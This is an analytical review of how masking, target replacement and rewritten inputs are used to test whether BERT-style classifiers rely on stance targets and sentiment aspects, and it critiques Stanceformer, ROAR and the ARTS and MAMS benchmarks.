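The strangeness of masked inputs can have a very large effect on accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. Only about 13 of the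 76 points lost can be attributed to missing information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal partly reject this way of stating the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, the cause of a change in output is clear, because the experimenter replaced part of the input. The difficulty is that people expect the change to show what the model learned from its training data, but the model did not learn from that data how to respond to a blank.

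Their example is a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves a single mask token as the whole input, so the classifier gives the same answer every time. Since that token never occurred in the sentiment training, the answer depends largely on the pre-trained weights, the random seed and the training settings. By the same reasoning, two rumour classifiers that had learned to use the source tweet equally well could respond differently when it is empty.

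Masking can also push a classifier systematically towards one label. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a brain-scan classifier whose prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each label with and without masking. The same comparison would be useful for the rumour classifier. If an empty source pushes BERTweet towards "comment", many "support" predictions will change and most "comment" predictions will stay the same, regardless of what the source had contributed. Li and Scarton's percentages don't show which labels replaced the original ones.

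The measured effect of masking text depends heavily on what replaces it. *OmniTrace* (2026) measures how much less probable a model's answer becomes when one passage of a document is missing. Overwriting every token of a random passage with the same average vector lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was chosen, so each answer token kept on average only 18% of its original probability. Replacing the passage with blank tokens lowered it by 0.03 nats per token, so the answer tokens kept 97%. For video and audio, the choice of replacement made little difference.

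Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen words from the input to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Accuracy fell least when the words were replaced with mask tokens or the model was prevented from attending to them. Setting the word vectors to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using mask tokens, and deleting the words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention to them. Li and Scarton's use of white space is closest to deletion, so another method would probably have reduced accuracy less.

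### Remedies and their costs

Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare techniques that rank pixels by importance. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy falls. The new network has learned from images with the same kind of gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) applied a version of ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, removing words in several rounds, and found that the quality of a ranking depends on both the model and the task.

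ROAR takes a lot of compute, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of ranking technique and share of pixels removed. More importantly, it tests retrained networks rather than the original. Removing the entire source tweet and retraining produces the partial-input model, which may do well even if the original classifier relied on the source.

Two further objections apply to ROAR as a way of ranking explanations. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, note that the pattern of removed parts can reveal the label to the retrained network. This matters less when the experimenter empties the whole target slot, because the pattern is then the same for every example, but it could still matter if the number of mask tokens matches the length of the missing name. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps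 of image classifiers. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores improved in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on masked inputs so that masks are familiar at test time. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. At test time they masked the entire input, which left only its length. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning with masks. The method did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs across 16 datasets. However, it took about twice as many passes through the training data, and some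 runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to train properly on two artificial datasets.

Hase and colleagues did something similar, adding to each batch a copy of every example with 50% to 95% of its tokens missing. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing tokens and, on average, 0.7 points less accurate on complete ones. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the most important words their search found lowered the model's confidence by 73 points after ordinary training and by 48 after training with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to missing tokens being unfamiliar to the ordinarily trained model, though other effects of the different training could also have contributed.

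One could blank the source tweet in some of a rumour classifier's training examples and keep their labels, so that an empty source would be an ordinary input. But these examples would also train the classifier to predict without the source, which might reduce the reliance that the experimenter wants to measure. The result would also hold only for the new classifier, not for an existing one. Zheng and colleagues accept this limitation and fine-tune a separate copy with random masks. At test time they never remove a larger share of the input than they masked during training. A short target name fits easily within such a limit, but a source tweet may not, because it can be half of the input.

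Experimenters can also replace words with real text instead of mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model to write fluent replacements for chosen words in film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as unfamiliar if the tested model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-following version of Google's model Gemma, 93% to 99% of the sentences with mask tokens were unfamiliar, compared with 1% to 11% of those with written replacements. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, fewer than 3% were unfamiliar with either method. However, this low figure may only reflect that fine-tuning for classification made the model worse at distinguishing normal text from strange text.

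Li and Scarton need no second model to swap source tweets, because real ones are already available. Each text is ordinary on its own, but the pairing is unusual because every reply in the training data followed its own source. Training on a dataset such as tWT–WT, which deliberately pairs tweets with the wrong merger, exposes the model to mismatches. Swapping in real text can change the correct label, so the experimenter has to know the new one.

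The cheapest remedy leaves the classifier alone and corrects its outputs. Sridhar and colleagues take the vector z of scores that the classifier gives to the labels of a masked input and compute

R(z) = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the prediction for the complete input as often as possible. With four stance labels, W and b contain only 20 numbers in total. In tests on medical images, tables of patient data and exam questions (the last with the language model Llama-3.1-8B), the correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. In a test of reliance, it might remove too much, because if "support" really does become less likely without the source, the correction would treat part of that shift as bias. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds that badly calibrated probabilities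 can distort such tests. This matters most when reliance is measured by changes in probability rather than by the number of changed labels.

### BERTweet with the wrong target

Akash, Fahmy and Trabelsi (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?*, gave BERTweet wrong targets to check a measure of target quality. They wanted to use BERTweet's stance score to judge the targets that language models generate when they have to work out a text's target themselves. They fine-tuned BERTweet on four datasets with 19 targets in total, putting the correct target before the text, and then varied the quality of the target. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, separately for texts that mention their target and texts that don't.

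| Target given | Target in text | Target not in text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.67 | 34.65 |
| Correct, with words changed or removed | 35.30 | 32.54 |
| None | 31.02 | 30.37 |
| Incorrect | 25.58 | 23.58 |
| Random words | 18.66 | 14.00 |

An incorrect target lowered the score by 16 points when the text mentioned the correct one and by 11 when it didn't. A classifier that ignored the target would have scored the same with either, so this one uses it. The comparison with no target is less certain, because Akash and colleagues don't say whether they retrained BERTweet without targets or only removed them at test time. They also don't explain how they chose the incorrect targets. If these were unrelated to the text, the right answer would often have been "none", but the score still used the labels for the original target, so a classifier that answered "none" would have lost points.

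Random words contain no more information about the target than an empty slot does, but the scores with random words were 12 and 16 points lower. These lower scores are close to the macro-F1 of 16.7 that a classifier would get by giving every text the same label, if the three labels were equally common. The random words may therefore have pushed BERTweet towards a single label, much as masking pushed the brain-scan classifier towards "healthy".

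## Stanceformer: small drops from masked targets, and a model with extra attention on them

In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, wrong targets lowered BERTweet's score by up to 16 points, so that classifier clearly used the targets it received. Garg and Caragea argue that BERT-style stance classifiers make little use of the target, because hiding it hardly lowered their scores. They attribute this to the attention mechanism. Their second piece of evidence is their own model, Stanceformer, which changes one attention head to give more weight to the target's tokens. On three stance datasets, this change raised the average score of every BERT-style model they tried.

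### Scores without the target

One of their datasets is SemEval-2016, from which they left out the tweets about climate change because the labels for that target are very uneven. The four remaining targets are atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Together these have 2,160 tweets for training, 359 for validation and 1,080 for testing. For each target they average the F1 scores for "in favour" and "against", then average the results over the four targets. Every score is the mean of three training runs.

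With the target hidden, BERT's score fell 1.19 points, from 61.31 to 60.12, and BERTweet's fell 1.60 points, from 64.23 to 62.63.

Garg and Caragea did the same with aspects in sentiment analysis. BERTweet had both the smallest drop in macro-F1, 0.16 points on restaurant reviews from a 2015 contest, and the largest, 4.50 points on laptop reviews from 2014. The drop on laptops suggests that the architecture can use aspects, so the small drop on restaurants probably has another cause. The restaurant data may contain fewer sentences that praise one thing and criticise another.

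The paper says that the target was "hidden from the model completely", but not whether it was hidden in training, at test time or both. If it was both, the score of 60.12 comes from a partial-input model and is not direct evidence about ordinary BERT. If it was only at test time, the drop is evidence about the ordinary classifier, although the unfamiliar empty slot may have contributed to it.

For the reviews, the paper also doesn't specify whether the aspect was hidden in the target slot, in the sentence or in both. "Completely" suggests both, but even that could leave a clue if a mask token replaces the word in the review, because the token marks where the aspect stood. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", a mask token straight after "hated their" shows that the target is something the customer hated, so the classifier could identify the sentiment without the word "fajitas".

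### The argument for inattention

A stance is always towards something, so on this view a classifier that ignores the target isn't doing stance detection, however well it scores. Garg and Caragea say that similar scores with and without the target undermine the task's significance. The small drops from masking the target occur in two models and two tasks. A plausible explanation is that the target usually takes up only a few tokens, softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all tokens, and fine-tuning rewards correct labels however the model reaches them. A classifier might therefore learn early on to rely on the words of the tweet and never learn to use the target. If so, increasing its attention to the target should improve its score, and Garg and Caragea report that it does.

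Garg and Caragea conclude that existing transformers "lack the capability to prioritize targets effectively". That is too strong for BERT, which scored about 25 points higher with the target than without it on tWT–WT, where the labels depend on the target. They cite Kaushal and colleagues, who built that dataset, as finding that models tend to overlook targets. But that finding comes from classifiers trained without targets, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers trained with them.

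The small drops are also weak evidence for the narrower claim that BERT makes little use of targets after training on data like SemEval-2016, because gains and losses on individual tweets cancel out and perhaps few of the tweets need the target.

Climate change was the only one of the five targets for which "in favour" is the most common label, so leaving it out also made knowing the target less useful. When the words of a tweet don't help, the best guess is now "against" for every remaining target.

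In the example tweet that opens the Stanceformer paper, the writer calls a woman's wish to be equal to a man a monstrosity. The correct label is "against" the feminist movement, and a reader could easily guess from the tweet alone which of the four targets was meant.

### How much of the drop could be chance

A test set of 1,080 tweets is small for measuring a difference of one or two points. If a classifier is right on 70% of them, the standard error of its accuracy is

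√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1080) = 0.014

or 1.4 points. Comparing two classifiers on the same tweets is more precise, because they get many of the same tweets right or wrong. For a small difference in accuracy, the standard error is then about √(D/n), where n is the number of tweets and D is the share on which exactly one of the two is right. If D is 10%, this gives 1.0 point, and if it is 20%, 1.4 points. In either case, a difference of 1.19 or 1.60 points would be less than two standard errors from zero.

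These figures are for accuracy. The F1 scores are noisier because few of the test tweets are in favour of their target. The percentages in Mohammad and colleagues work out to 32 such tweets about atheism, 58 about the feminist movement, 45 about Clinton and 46 about abortion. If a classifier finds half of the 45 tweets in favour of Clinton, the standard error of that recall alone is about 7 points.

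A few tweets can therefore move the overall score by as much as hiding the target did. Suppose 32 atheism tweets are in favour and 160 are against. A classifier gives each label to the correct number of tweets, but only 18 of its "in favour" labels and 130 of its "against" labels are right. Its F1 is 2 × 18 / (32 + 32), or 56.3%, for "in favour" and 81.3% for "against". If it then corrects four in-favour tweets that it had labelled "against", the first F1 rises to 2 × 22 / (36 + 32), or 64.7%, and the second to 82.3%. The average for atheism rises by 4.7 points and the average over the four targets by 1.19, so four tweets in 1,080 could account for BERT's entire drop.

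Training also adds random variation to the scores. Averaging over three runs reduces this variation but not the sampling error, because every run uses the same test tweets. If single runs have a standard deviation of s points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of s√(2/3) from training alone. For the 1.19-point drop to exceed two of these standard errors, s would have to be below 0.73. Garg and Caragea don't report the spread of their runs. Kaushal and colleagues found a gap of 2.3 points on a dataset with only one target, where the target could make no difference.

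The drops are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of about three points. Both models scored lower without the target, which makes a real loss somewhat more likely, though the two results are not independent because they come from the same test tweets.

### How the Target Awareness matrix works

Stanceformer adds one term to the attention formula:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + αM) V

M, the Target Awareness matrix, has a row and a column for every input token. An entry is 1 if its row and column both belong to target tokens, and 0 otherwise. The number α sets the size of the boost, and Garg and Caragea choose it by trying the ten values from 0.1 to 1.0. They use the matrix in both fine-tuning and testing.

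The modified head adds α to the attention score whenever a target token attends to a target token, including itself, and then applies the softmax as usual.

If each word is one token, the tweet "Women deserve equality at work" with the target "feminist movement" gives an input of ten tokens: CLS, five from the tweet, SEP, two from the target and a final SEP. If all the attention scores start at 0, every token gives each of the ten a weight of 10%, so 20% goes to the target.

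With α = 0.8, the row for "feminist" changes. Its scores for "feminist" and "movement" are now 0.8, and the softmax uses exp(0.8) = 2.23 for these two and exp(0) = 1 for the other eight. The share that goes to the target is

2 × 2.23 / (2 × 2.23 + 8) = 0.36

so it rises from 20% to 36%, and the row for "movement" changes in the same way. The rows for CLS, SEP and the five tweet tokens don't change, because M is 0 everywhere in them. CLS still gives the target 20% of its attention in that layer.

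More generally, if a target token gave the share s to the target before the boost, it gives

s′ = s exp(α) / (1 − s + s exp(α))

afterwards. The boost has most effect at middling values of s. With α = 0.8, a share of 1% becomes 2%, and a share of 90% becomes 95%. In the ten-token example, the largest value that they tried, α = 1.0, would give 40%.

This is unexpected in a model with "enhanced attention towards the targets". The classification head normally receives only the CLS vector, and the matrix does not increase CLS's attention to the target. It makes the target's tokens attend more to one another, and therefore less to everything else. In the example, the share of attention that "feminist" gives to tokens outside the target falls from 80% to 64%, so its vector takes in less of the tweet. Making the whole input attend more to the target would require adding α in the target's columns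 in every row. CLS would then also give the target 36% of its attention.

The boost can affect the label only indirectly. It changes the target tokens' vectors, which CLS may use in a later layer, either directly or through the tweet tokens. A boost in the last layer would not affect a classifier that uses only the CLS vector, because the network would discard the altered vectors. The paper puts the matrix in a "specific layer and head" but doesn't identify them, although the choice matters. The other 143 heads of the smaller BERT would work as before.

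If a target is a single token, the block of ones has only one entry. The boost then makes that token attend more to itself, which does little to relate the target to the tweet.

It is also unclear whether the attention on the target is still higher after training. Fine-tuning adjusts the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it can strengthen the boost or cancel it. Ordinary BERT could also learn a similar boost. Every token's starting vector contains a part that identifies its slot, and the query and key matrices can use this part to give a higher score to any pair of tokens in the target slot.

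### Gains and exceptions

Garg and Caragea added the matrix to three BERT-style models for each of three datasets. The Covid-19 dataset covers face masks, the US health official Anthony Fauci, stay-at-home orders and school closures. The much larger P-Stance dataset covers Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. CT-BERT is a BERT model pre-trained on tweets about Covid-19, and WS-BERT also receives background on the target from Wikipedia.

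| Dataset | Model | Without the matrix | With the matrix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | BERT | 61.31 | 62.38 | 1.07 |
| SemEval-2016 | BERTweet | 64.23 | 66.01 | 1.78 |
| SemEval-2016 | WS-BERT | 66.98 | 68.44 | 1.46 |
| Covid-19 | BERT | 70.76 | 71.65 | 0.89 |
| Covid-19 | CT-BERT | 82.24 | 83.16 | 0.92 |
| Covid-19 | WS-BERT | 82.67 | 84.05 | 1.38 |
| P-Stance | BERT | 78.59 | 78.88 | 0.29 |
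| P-Stance | BERTweet | 79.36 | 80.59 | 1.23 |
| P-Stance | WS-BERT | 82.60 | 83.30 | 0.70 |

Most of the gains are small compared with the sampling error, but all nine are positive. If the matrix had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, nine positive results would occur about once in 500 times. The comparisons are not independent, because the three models for each dataset share the same test tweets. Even so, the nine gains together are better evidence of a real effect than any single gain.

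The results for individual targets vary more. Of the 33 scores behind these averages, 29 rose and four fell. BERT lost 0.33 points on atheism, 0.16 on Fauci and 0.96 on Sanders. CT-BERT lost 5.09 points on school closures, from 85.32 to 80.23, and gained 4.33 on stay-at-home orders. The Covid test set has only 800 tweets for its four targets, so chance could account for much of both the loss and the gain.

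The largest gains came from the language model Llama-2, which Garg and Caragea fine-tuned in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On P-Stance, the matrix raised the smaller model's score from 68.51 to 75.02 and the larger one's from 72.31 to 75.65. These are single runs, and the scores without the matrix seem too low. The two models had already scored 68.25 and 71.92 before any fine-tuning, so training on 17,224 labelled tweets added less than half a point to each, while a small change to the attention scores added 6.51 points to the smaller model. The ordinary fine-tuning had probably gone badly. On the legalisation of abortion, the matrix lowered the smaller model's score by 4.91 points and raised the larger one's by 6.53.

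The search for α could also have produced some of the gains, because it gives Stanceformer ten attempts and the unmodified model only one. If α made no difference and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, averages of three runs would have a standard deviation of 0.69. The best of ten such averages would then be 1.07 points too high on average, which is the same as BERT's gain on SemEval-2016. The full inflation would occur only if α were chosen using the test scores. Choosing it on the validation tweets, as is normal practice, would remove most of the inflation.

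BERT probably had room for improvement on this dataset. It averages 61.31 on the four targets used here, and 62.38 with the matrix. An older, simpler classifier by Mohammad and colleagues, which counts character sequences, averages 62.3 when it includes a feature for whether the tweet names the target. BERT had somewhat less training data, because 359 tweets went to validation. But when a large pre-trained network scores slightly below such a simple classifier, many changes to its training might raise its score by a point, including changes that have nothing to do with the target.

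### Do the gains confirm the diagnosis?

The gains are what one would expect if BERT neglects its targets and the matrix makes it use them, but they could have other causes. The matrix makes "feminist" and "movement" attend more to each other, which might help the network represent the two words as one concept. That could improve even a classifier that already used its targets. The extra term could also help by disturbing one head during fine-tuning, in which case it wouldn't matter which tokens received the boost.

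The experiment lacks a control that gives other tokens an equal boost. For a two-token target, one could place the same two-by-two block of ones on two neighbouring words of the tweet, in the same layer and head, and search the same ten values of α. If this also raised BERT's score by about a point, the gain would not depend on attention to the target. If only the block on the target helped, Garg and Caragea's explanation would be much more convincing, although the effect on the target's representation could still explain the gain instead.

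Alamr and colleagues included such a control when they tested labelled examples. Examples about the correct target raised the score by 10.27 points, but examples about other targets also raised it by 1.53, so part of the gain came from having examples at all. Stanceformer's gains on SemEval-2016 are between one and two points, and a general effect of 1.5 points would explain nearly all of that.

Even with this control, a higher score would not show that the model relies more on the target. Testing that would require replacing the targets and comparing BERT's predictions with and without the matrix. If the diagnosis is right, replacing the target should change the modified model's predictions more often, and change them to the correct new label. The best tweets for this test would again be those with an opinion about something else, whose share ranges from 27% for the feminist movement to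 46% for atheism, according to Mohammad and colleagues.

Garg and Caragea also examine four individual examples with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. LIME deletes random sets of words from the input, runs the classifier on each shortened version, and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

g(z) = b + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is missing, and g(z) approximates the probability of the label. Versions that keep more of the original words count more in the fit. The weight wⱼ is the estimated contribution of word j, so a large weight on the target's words would suggest that the prediction depended on them. This estimate is closer to a measure of reliance than an attention weight is, because LIME changes the input and records what happens to the output.

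Four examples are too few to establish how a model generally behaves. Even if they were chosen at random and all showed the same pattern, the pattern might hold for only 47% of tweets, since four random tweets would then still all show it about 5% of the time. Averaging the target words' weights over all 1,080 test tweets, for BERT with and without the matrix, would be far more informative. Those averages should still be interpreted with some caution, because deleting words, like blanking the target, gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs.

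## Aspect-based sentiment: masked opinion words and rewritten reviews

Garg and Caragea's sentiment classifiers scored only a few points lower when the aspect was hidden, perhaps because few review sentences contain conflicting opinions. If a customer praises both the food and the service, a classifier can label both aspects correctly even if the input doesn't specify which one to judge. This explanation can be checked because annotators have marked which words in review data express the opinion about each aspect. Researchers have used these markings to hide or rewrite the opinion words.

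### Hiding opinion words while the aspect stays visible

Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, fine-tuned BERT on restaurant and laptop reviews from the sentiment task of SemEval-2016. They gave BERT each aspect category as a question, such as "What do you think of the QUALITY of FOOD?" They masked only words in the review and left the question visible in every condition.

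For each kind of masking, Wagner and Foster masked the training and test reviews in the same way and trained twelve new classifiers, as in ROAR. The table gives average accuracies.

| Words of the review that BERT sees | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All words | 84.6 |
| Only the opinion words about the aspect | 90.1 |
| Only the opinion words about every aspect | 87.5 |
| All except the opinion words about the aspect | 78.1 |
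| All except the opinion words about every aspect | 72.8 |
| None | 69.3 |

Always answering "positive" would score 65.8%. A classifier given only the question and the length of the review scores 3.5 points higher, so the aspect alone is a weak predictor of the sentiment.

When BERT is given only the opinion words about the aspect it is classifying, the annotators have already selected the right opinion for it. Its accuracy is 2.6 points lower when it is given the opinion words about every aspect and has to use the question to select the right one. The two conditions differ only for sentences with several aspects, which are about 15% of all sentences. Each of these supplies at least two examples, so together they supply at least 26% of all examples (0.30 / 1.15). If the whole loss falls on these examples, BERT's accuracy on them drops by at most about ten points.

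That is a modest loss, but it doesn't show that BERT selects well, because the opinions in many of these sentences agree. Wagner and Foster never hid the question, so they didn't measure how much of the 87.5% depends on knowing the aspect. They could have measured this by training a classifier on the opinion words about every aspect, without the question.

When BERT was given only the relevant opinion words, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher than with the full review. Wagner and Foster conclude that the ordinary classifier doesn't use these words to their full potential. But part of the gain may come from neutral sentences that express no opinion. These contain no opinion words, so BERT receives only mask tokens and can learn to label such inputs "neutral". About 3.4% of the test examples are of this kind, so they could account for up to 3.4 of the 5.5 points.

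Accuracy was 78.1% with the relevant opinion words hidden and 72.8% with the other opinions hidden too, so opinions about other aspects added 5.3 points. In "Great food and the prices are very reasonable", for example, a classifier can still use "very reasonable" to predict that the food was good when "great" is hidden. Wagner and Foster infer that the ordinary classifier also draws on opinions about other aspects. The accuracies alone don't establish this, since they come from new classifiers that had only the remaining words as input.

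Their word counts are better evidence. They applied LIME to the ordinary classifier and listed the half of each review's words that most influenced the prediction. "Great" was in that half 99% of the time when it belonged to the opinion about the aspect, and 98% of the time when it didn't. Half is a generous cut-off, and LIME also gives high scores to words that count against the prediction, so "great" may often have had influence without deciding the label. Still, a classifier that used only the relevant opinion would have shown a clear difference between the two cases.

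### Reviews rewritten so that the aspects disagree

In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on sentences with misleading opinions about other aspects. They started from the SemEval-2014 laptop and restaurant reviews. In 83.9% of the laptop test examples and 79.6% of the restaurant ones, no other aspect differs in sentiment from the target aspect.

A program rewrote these examples in up to three ways. Take "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with burgers as the aspect:

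- It reversed the opinion about the aspect ("Terrible burgers, but crispy fries"), so the correct label becomes negative.
- It reversed the opinions about other aspects ("Tasty burgers, but soggy fries"), so the correct label stays positive. If another opinion already disagreed, the program strengthened it with a word such as "extremely".
- It added one to three opposing opinions about new aspects, for instance about poor service, and the correct label again stays positive.

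To reverse an opinion, the program looked up an antonym or inserted "not", and it replaced "and" with "but" where necessary. Two native speakers then checked the sentences. They judged about 92% to be fluent and 94% to 95% to have the intended sentiments, and annotators corrected the rest. The resulting Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS) has 1,877 laptop and 3,530 restaurant examples.

Xing and colleagues tested nine models on it, five of which are older networks without BERT. CapsBERT adds another network on top of BERT, and BERT-PT is BERT with extra pre-training on reviews. BERT-Sent is a partial-input model, which is given the review but not the aspect. The robustness score in the table counts an example as correct only if the model labels the original and all its rewritten versions correctly. The columns headed "retrained" give the score after training on both original and rewritten reviews.

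| Model | Laptops: original accuracy | Robustness score | Retrained | Restaurants: original accuracy | Robustness score | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 64.4 | 16.9 | 31.8 | 75.2 | 21.5 | 38.0 |
| GatedCNN | 65.7 | 10.3 | 41.9 | 77.0 | 13.1 | 37.5 |
| AttLSTM | 67.6 | 9.9 | 42.6 | 76.0 | 14.6 | 48.7 |
| TD-LSTM | 68.0 | 22.6 | 54.9 | 78.1 | 30.2 | 62.8 |
| GCN | 72.4 | 19.9 | 56.4 | 77.9 | 24.7 | 61.5 |
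| BERT-Sent | 73.0 | 17.4 | 53.9 | 80.6 | 10.9 | 45.8 |
| CapsBERT | 77.1 | 25.9 | 61.2 | 83.5 | 55.4 | 75.8 |
| BERT | 77.6 | 50.9 | 65.7 | 83.0 | 54.8 | 74.8 |
| BERT-PT | 78.5 | 53.3 | 66.9 | 86.7 | 59.3 | 74.6 |

Every model's robustness score is far below its original accuracy, but that score is also a much stricter measure. A classifier with an independent 83% chance of being right on each of four versions would get all four right only 47% of the time (0.83⁴).

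Comparing BERT with BERT-Sent, the version that never sees the aspect, is more informative. BERT is only 2.4 points more accurate on the original restaurant reviews, but its robustness score is 44 points higher. The accuracy gap alone would normally be taken as evidence that BERT hardly uses the aspect. On laptops, BERT leads by 4.6 points in accuracy and 34 in the robustness score.

BERT and BERT-Sent differed most when Xing and colleagues reversed the opinions about other aspects and also added opposing ones. On the restaurant sentences they rewrote, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.6% and BERT-Sent's from 89.9% to 11.9%. A score that far below chance means that BERT-Sent was predicting the majority sentiment. BERT mostly wasn't, although it had trained only on ordinary reviews, where doing so nearly always gives the right answer.

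Unlike the tWT–WT experiment, this one ran both tests on the same BERT classifier. The classifier had learned to use the aspect even though most of its training examples don't require it, and the ordinary test set showed almost no sign of this.

BERT had more trouble when the opinion about the aspect itself was reversed. Its accuracy on these restaurant sentences fell from 90.1% to 63.0%, compared with a drop from 83.0% to 79.2% when the program only added opposing opinions. But the reversal test doesn't specifically measure whether a classifier uses the aspect. If a sentence has only one aspect, a classifier that understands the new words can follow the reversal without knowing what the aspect is. BERT-Sent, which doesn't receive the aspect, was right on 59.4% of the reversed laptop sentences, while none of the five older networks exceeded 36%, although all five receive it. The older networks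 apparently missed the antonym or the "not".

The same weakness can make a model look robust when only the opinions about other aspects change. MemNet's accuracy on those laptop sentences fell by 3 points, compared with 21 for BERT. The correct label stays the same, so a model can pass without using the new words. The robustness score guards against this by also requiring a correct prediction on the reversed version.

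### Training on rewritten reviews

Xing and colleagues also ran the program on the training reviews and trained the models on the original and rewritten sentences together, which is called adversarial training. BERT's score rose by 14.7 points on laptops and 20.0 on restaurants. They recommend the method for making models more robust to other aspects.

However, BERT-Sent, which never sees the aspect, gained 36.5 and 34.9 points, so it must have learned something about the rewriting. The added opinions always come at the end and contradict the correct label, so a classifier could do well by ignoring the end of a long sentence. The program also took the added phrases from the whole dataset, so some of those added to the test sentences may have appeared in training. BERT could have learned the same regularities, so it's hard to say how much of its gain comes from better use of the aspect.

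### Real sentences with mixed opinions

*A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces MAMS (Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment), a dataset of real rather than artificial sentences, taken from New York restaurant reviews. Three language researchers labelled the sentences, and the dataset includes only those with at least two aspects that differ in sentiment. In one, the reviewer calls the decor nothing special but says that the "amazing food" makes up for it. One version of the dataset has 13,854 examples with aspect terms, and the other has 8,879 with aspect categories. By the paper's count, only 26.6% of the SemEval-2014 restaurant examples with aspect terms and 20.1% of the laptop ones come from sentences with mixed sentiments.

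A classifier that doesn't know the aspect gives one answer per sentence, so in MAMS it must be wrong about at least one aspect of each. With 2.62 aspect terms per sentence on average, its accuracy can't exceed

1 − 1/2.62 = 0.62

Always answering "neutral" would score 45% on the test set. Two simple networks given only the sentence scored 52.7% and 52.5%, while BERT, given the aspect as well, scored 82.2%. On the SemEval restaurant reviews, the same two networks scored about 76% and BERT scored 84.5%.

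Those networks are weaker than BERT in other ways too, so Xing and colleagues' comparison of BERT with and without the aspect is fairer. On MAMS, their BERT scored 84.5% with the aspect and 49.3% without it (BERT-Sent). Including the aspect therefore raised the score by about 35 points on MAMS, compared with 2.4 on the ordinary restaurant reviews.

Training on MAMS instead of the SemEval reviews also raised BERT's robustness score on the ARTS restaurant reviews from 54.8 to 62.8, while BERT-Sent's rose only from 10.9 to 13.0. BERT's gain was smaller than the one from adversarial training, but it is better evidence that BERT had learned to use the aspect more. MAMS also has about three times as many training examples as SemEval, which may have contributed to the gain.

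In 2026 researchers still use both datasets to test fine-tuned models. Du, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GHI*, start from DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and add layers that link the aspect to nearby words and to words connected with it by grammar. Over five training runs, this raised accuracy by 1.0 point on the ordinary restaurant reviews and 1.4 on the laptop ones. On ARTS the differences are larger:

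| Model | Restaurant ARTS | Laptop ARTS |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 74.97 | 67.71 |
| DeBERTa with the added layers | 81.08 | 76.13 |

These are accuracies over single examples, so they aren't comparable with the robustness scores above. Du and colleagues copied the figures for plain DeBERTa from a 2024 paper, and differences in training could explain part of the gap. They also didn't test a DeBERTa that isn't given the aspect. The results for the older networks showed that a better score on ARTS can come from handling antonyms and negation better.

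There has been little progress on MAMS. The new model scored 84.96%, slightly below the 85.10% that BERT-PT had already scored in the experiments by Xing and colleagues. Over the same years, the best accuracy on the ordinary restaurant reviews rose from 86.7% to 91.0%. Fine-tuned models may have reached a limit set by the labels. The *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022) describes Jiang and colleagues' method of building MAMS as unrealistic, and mentions a case where the annotation pairs an opinion about the food with a neutral one about "miscellaneous". Annotators could easily disagree about whether such a second opinion exists.

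### Sentiment in the aspect word itself

A classifier can also err by treating the aspect word itself as evidence of sentiment. "Desserts include flan and sopaipillas" only lists what is on offer, so the correct label for "desserts" is neutral. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Aspect Is Not You Need*, found that a fine-tuned BERT labelled it positive. They attribute this to pre-training, in which "desserts" often occurs near words of praise, giving the word's vector a positive sentiment.

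If they are right, replacing the aspect would change the prediction, and a simple count of changed predictions would suggest that the classifier uses its target. But the classifier would be using the aspect as evidence about the sentiment, when it should use the aspect only to find the right opinion.

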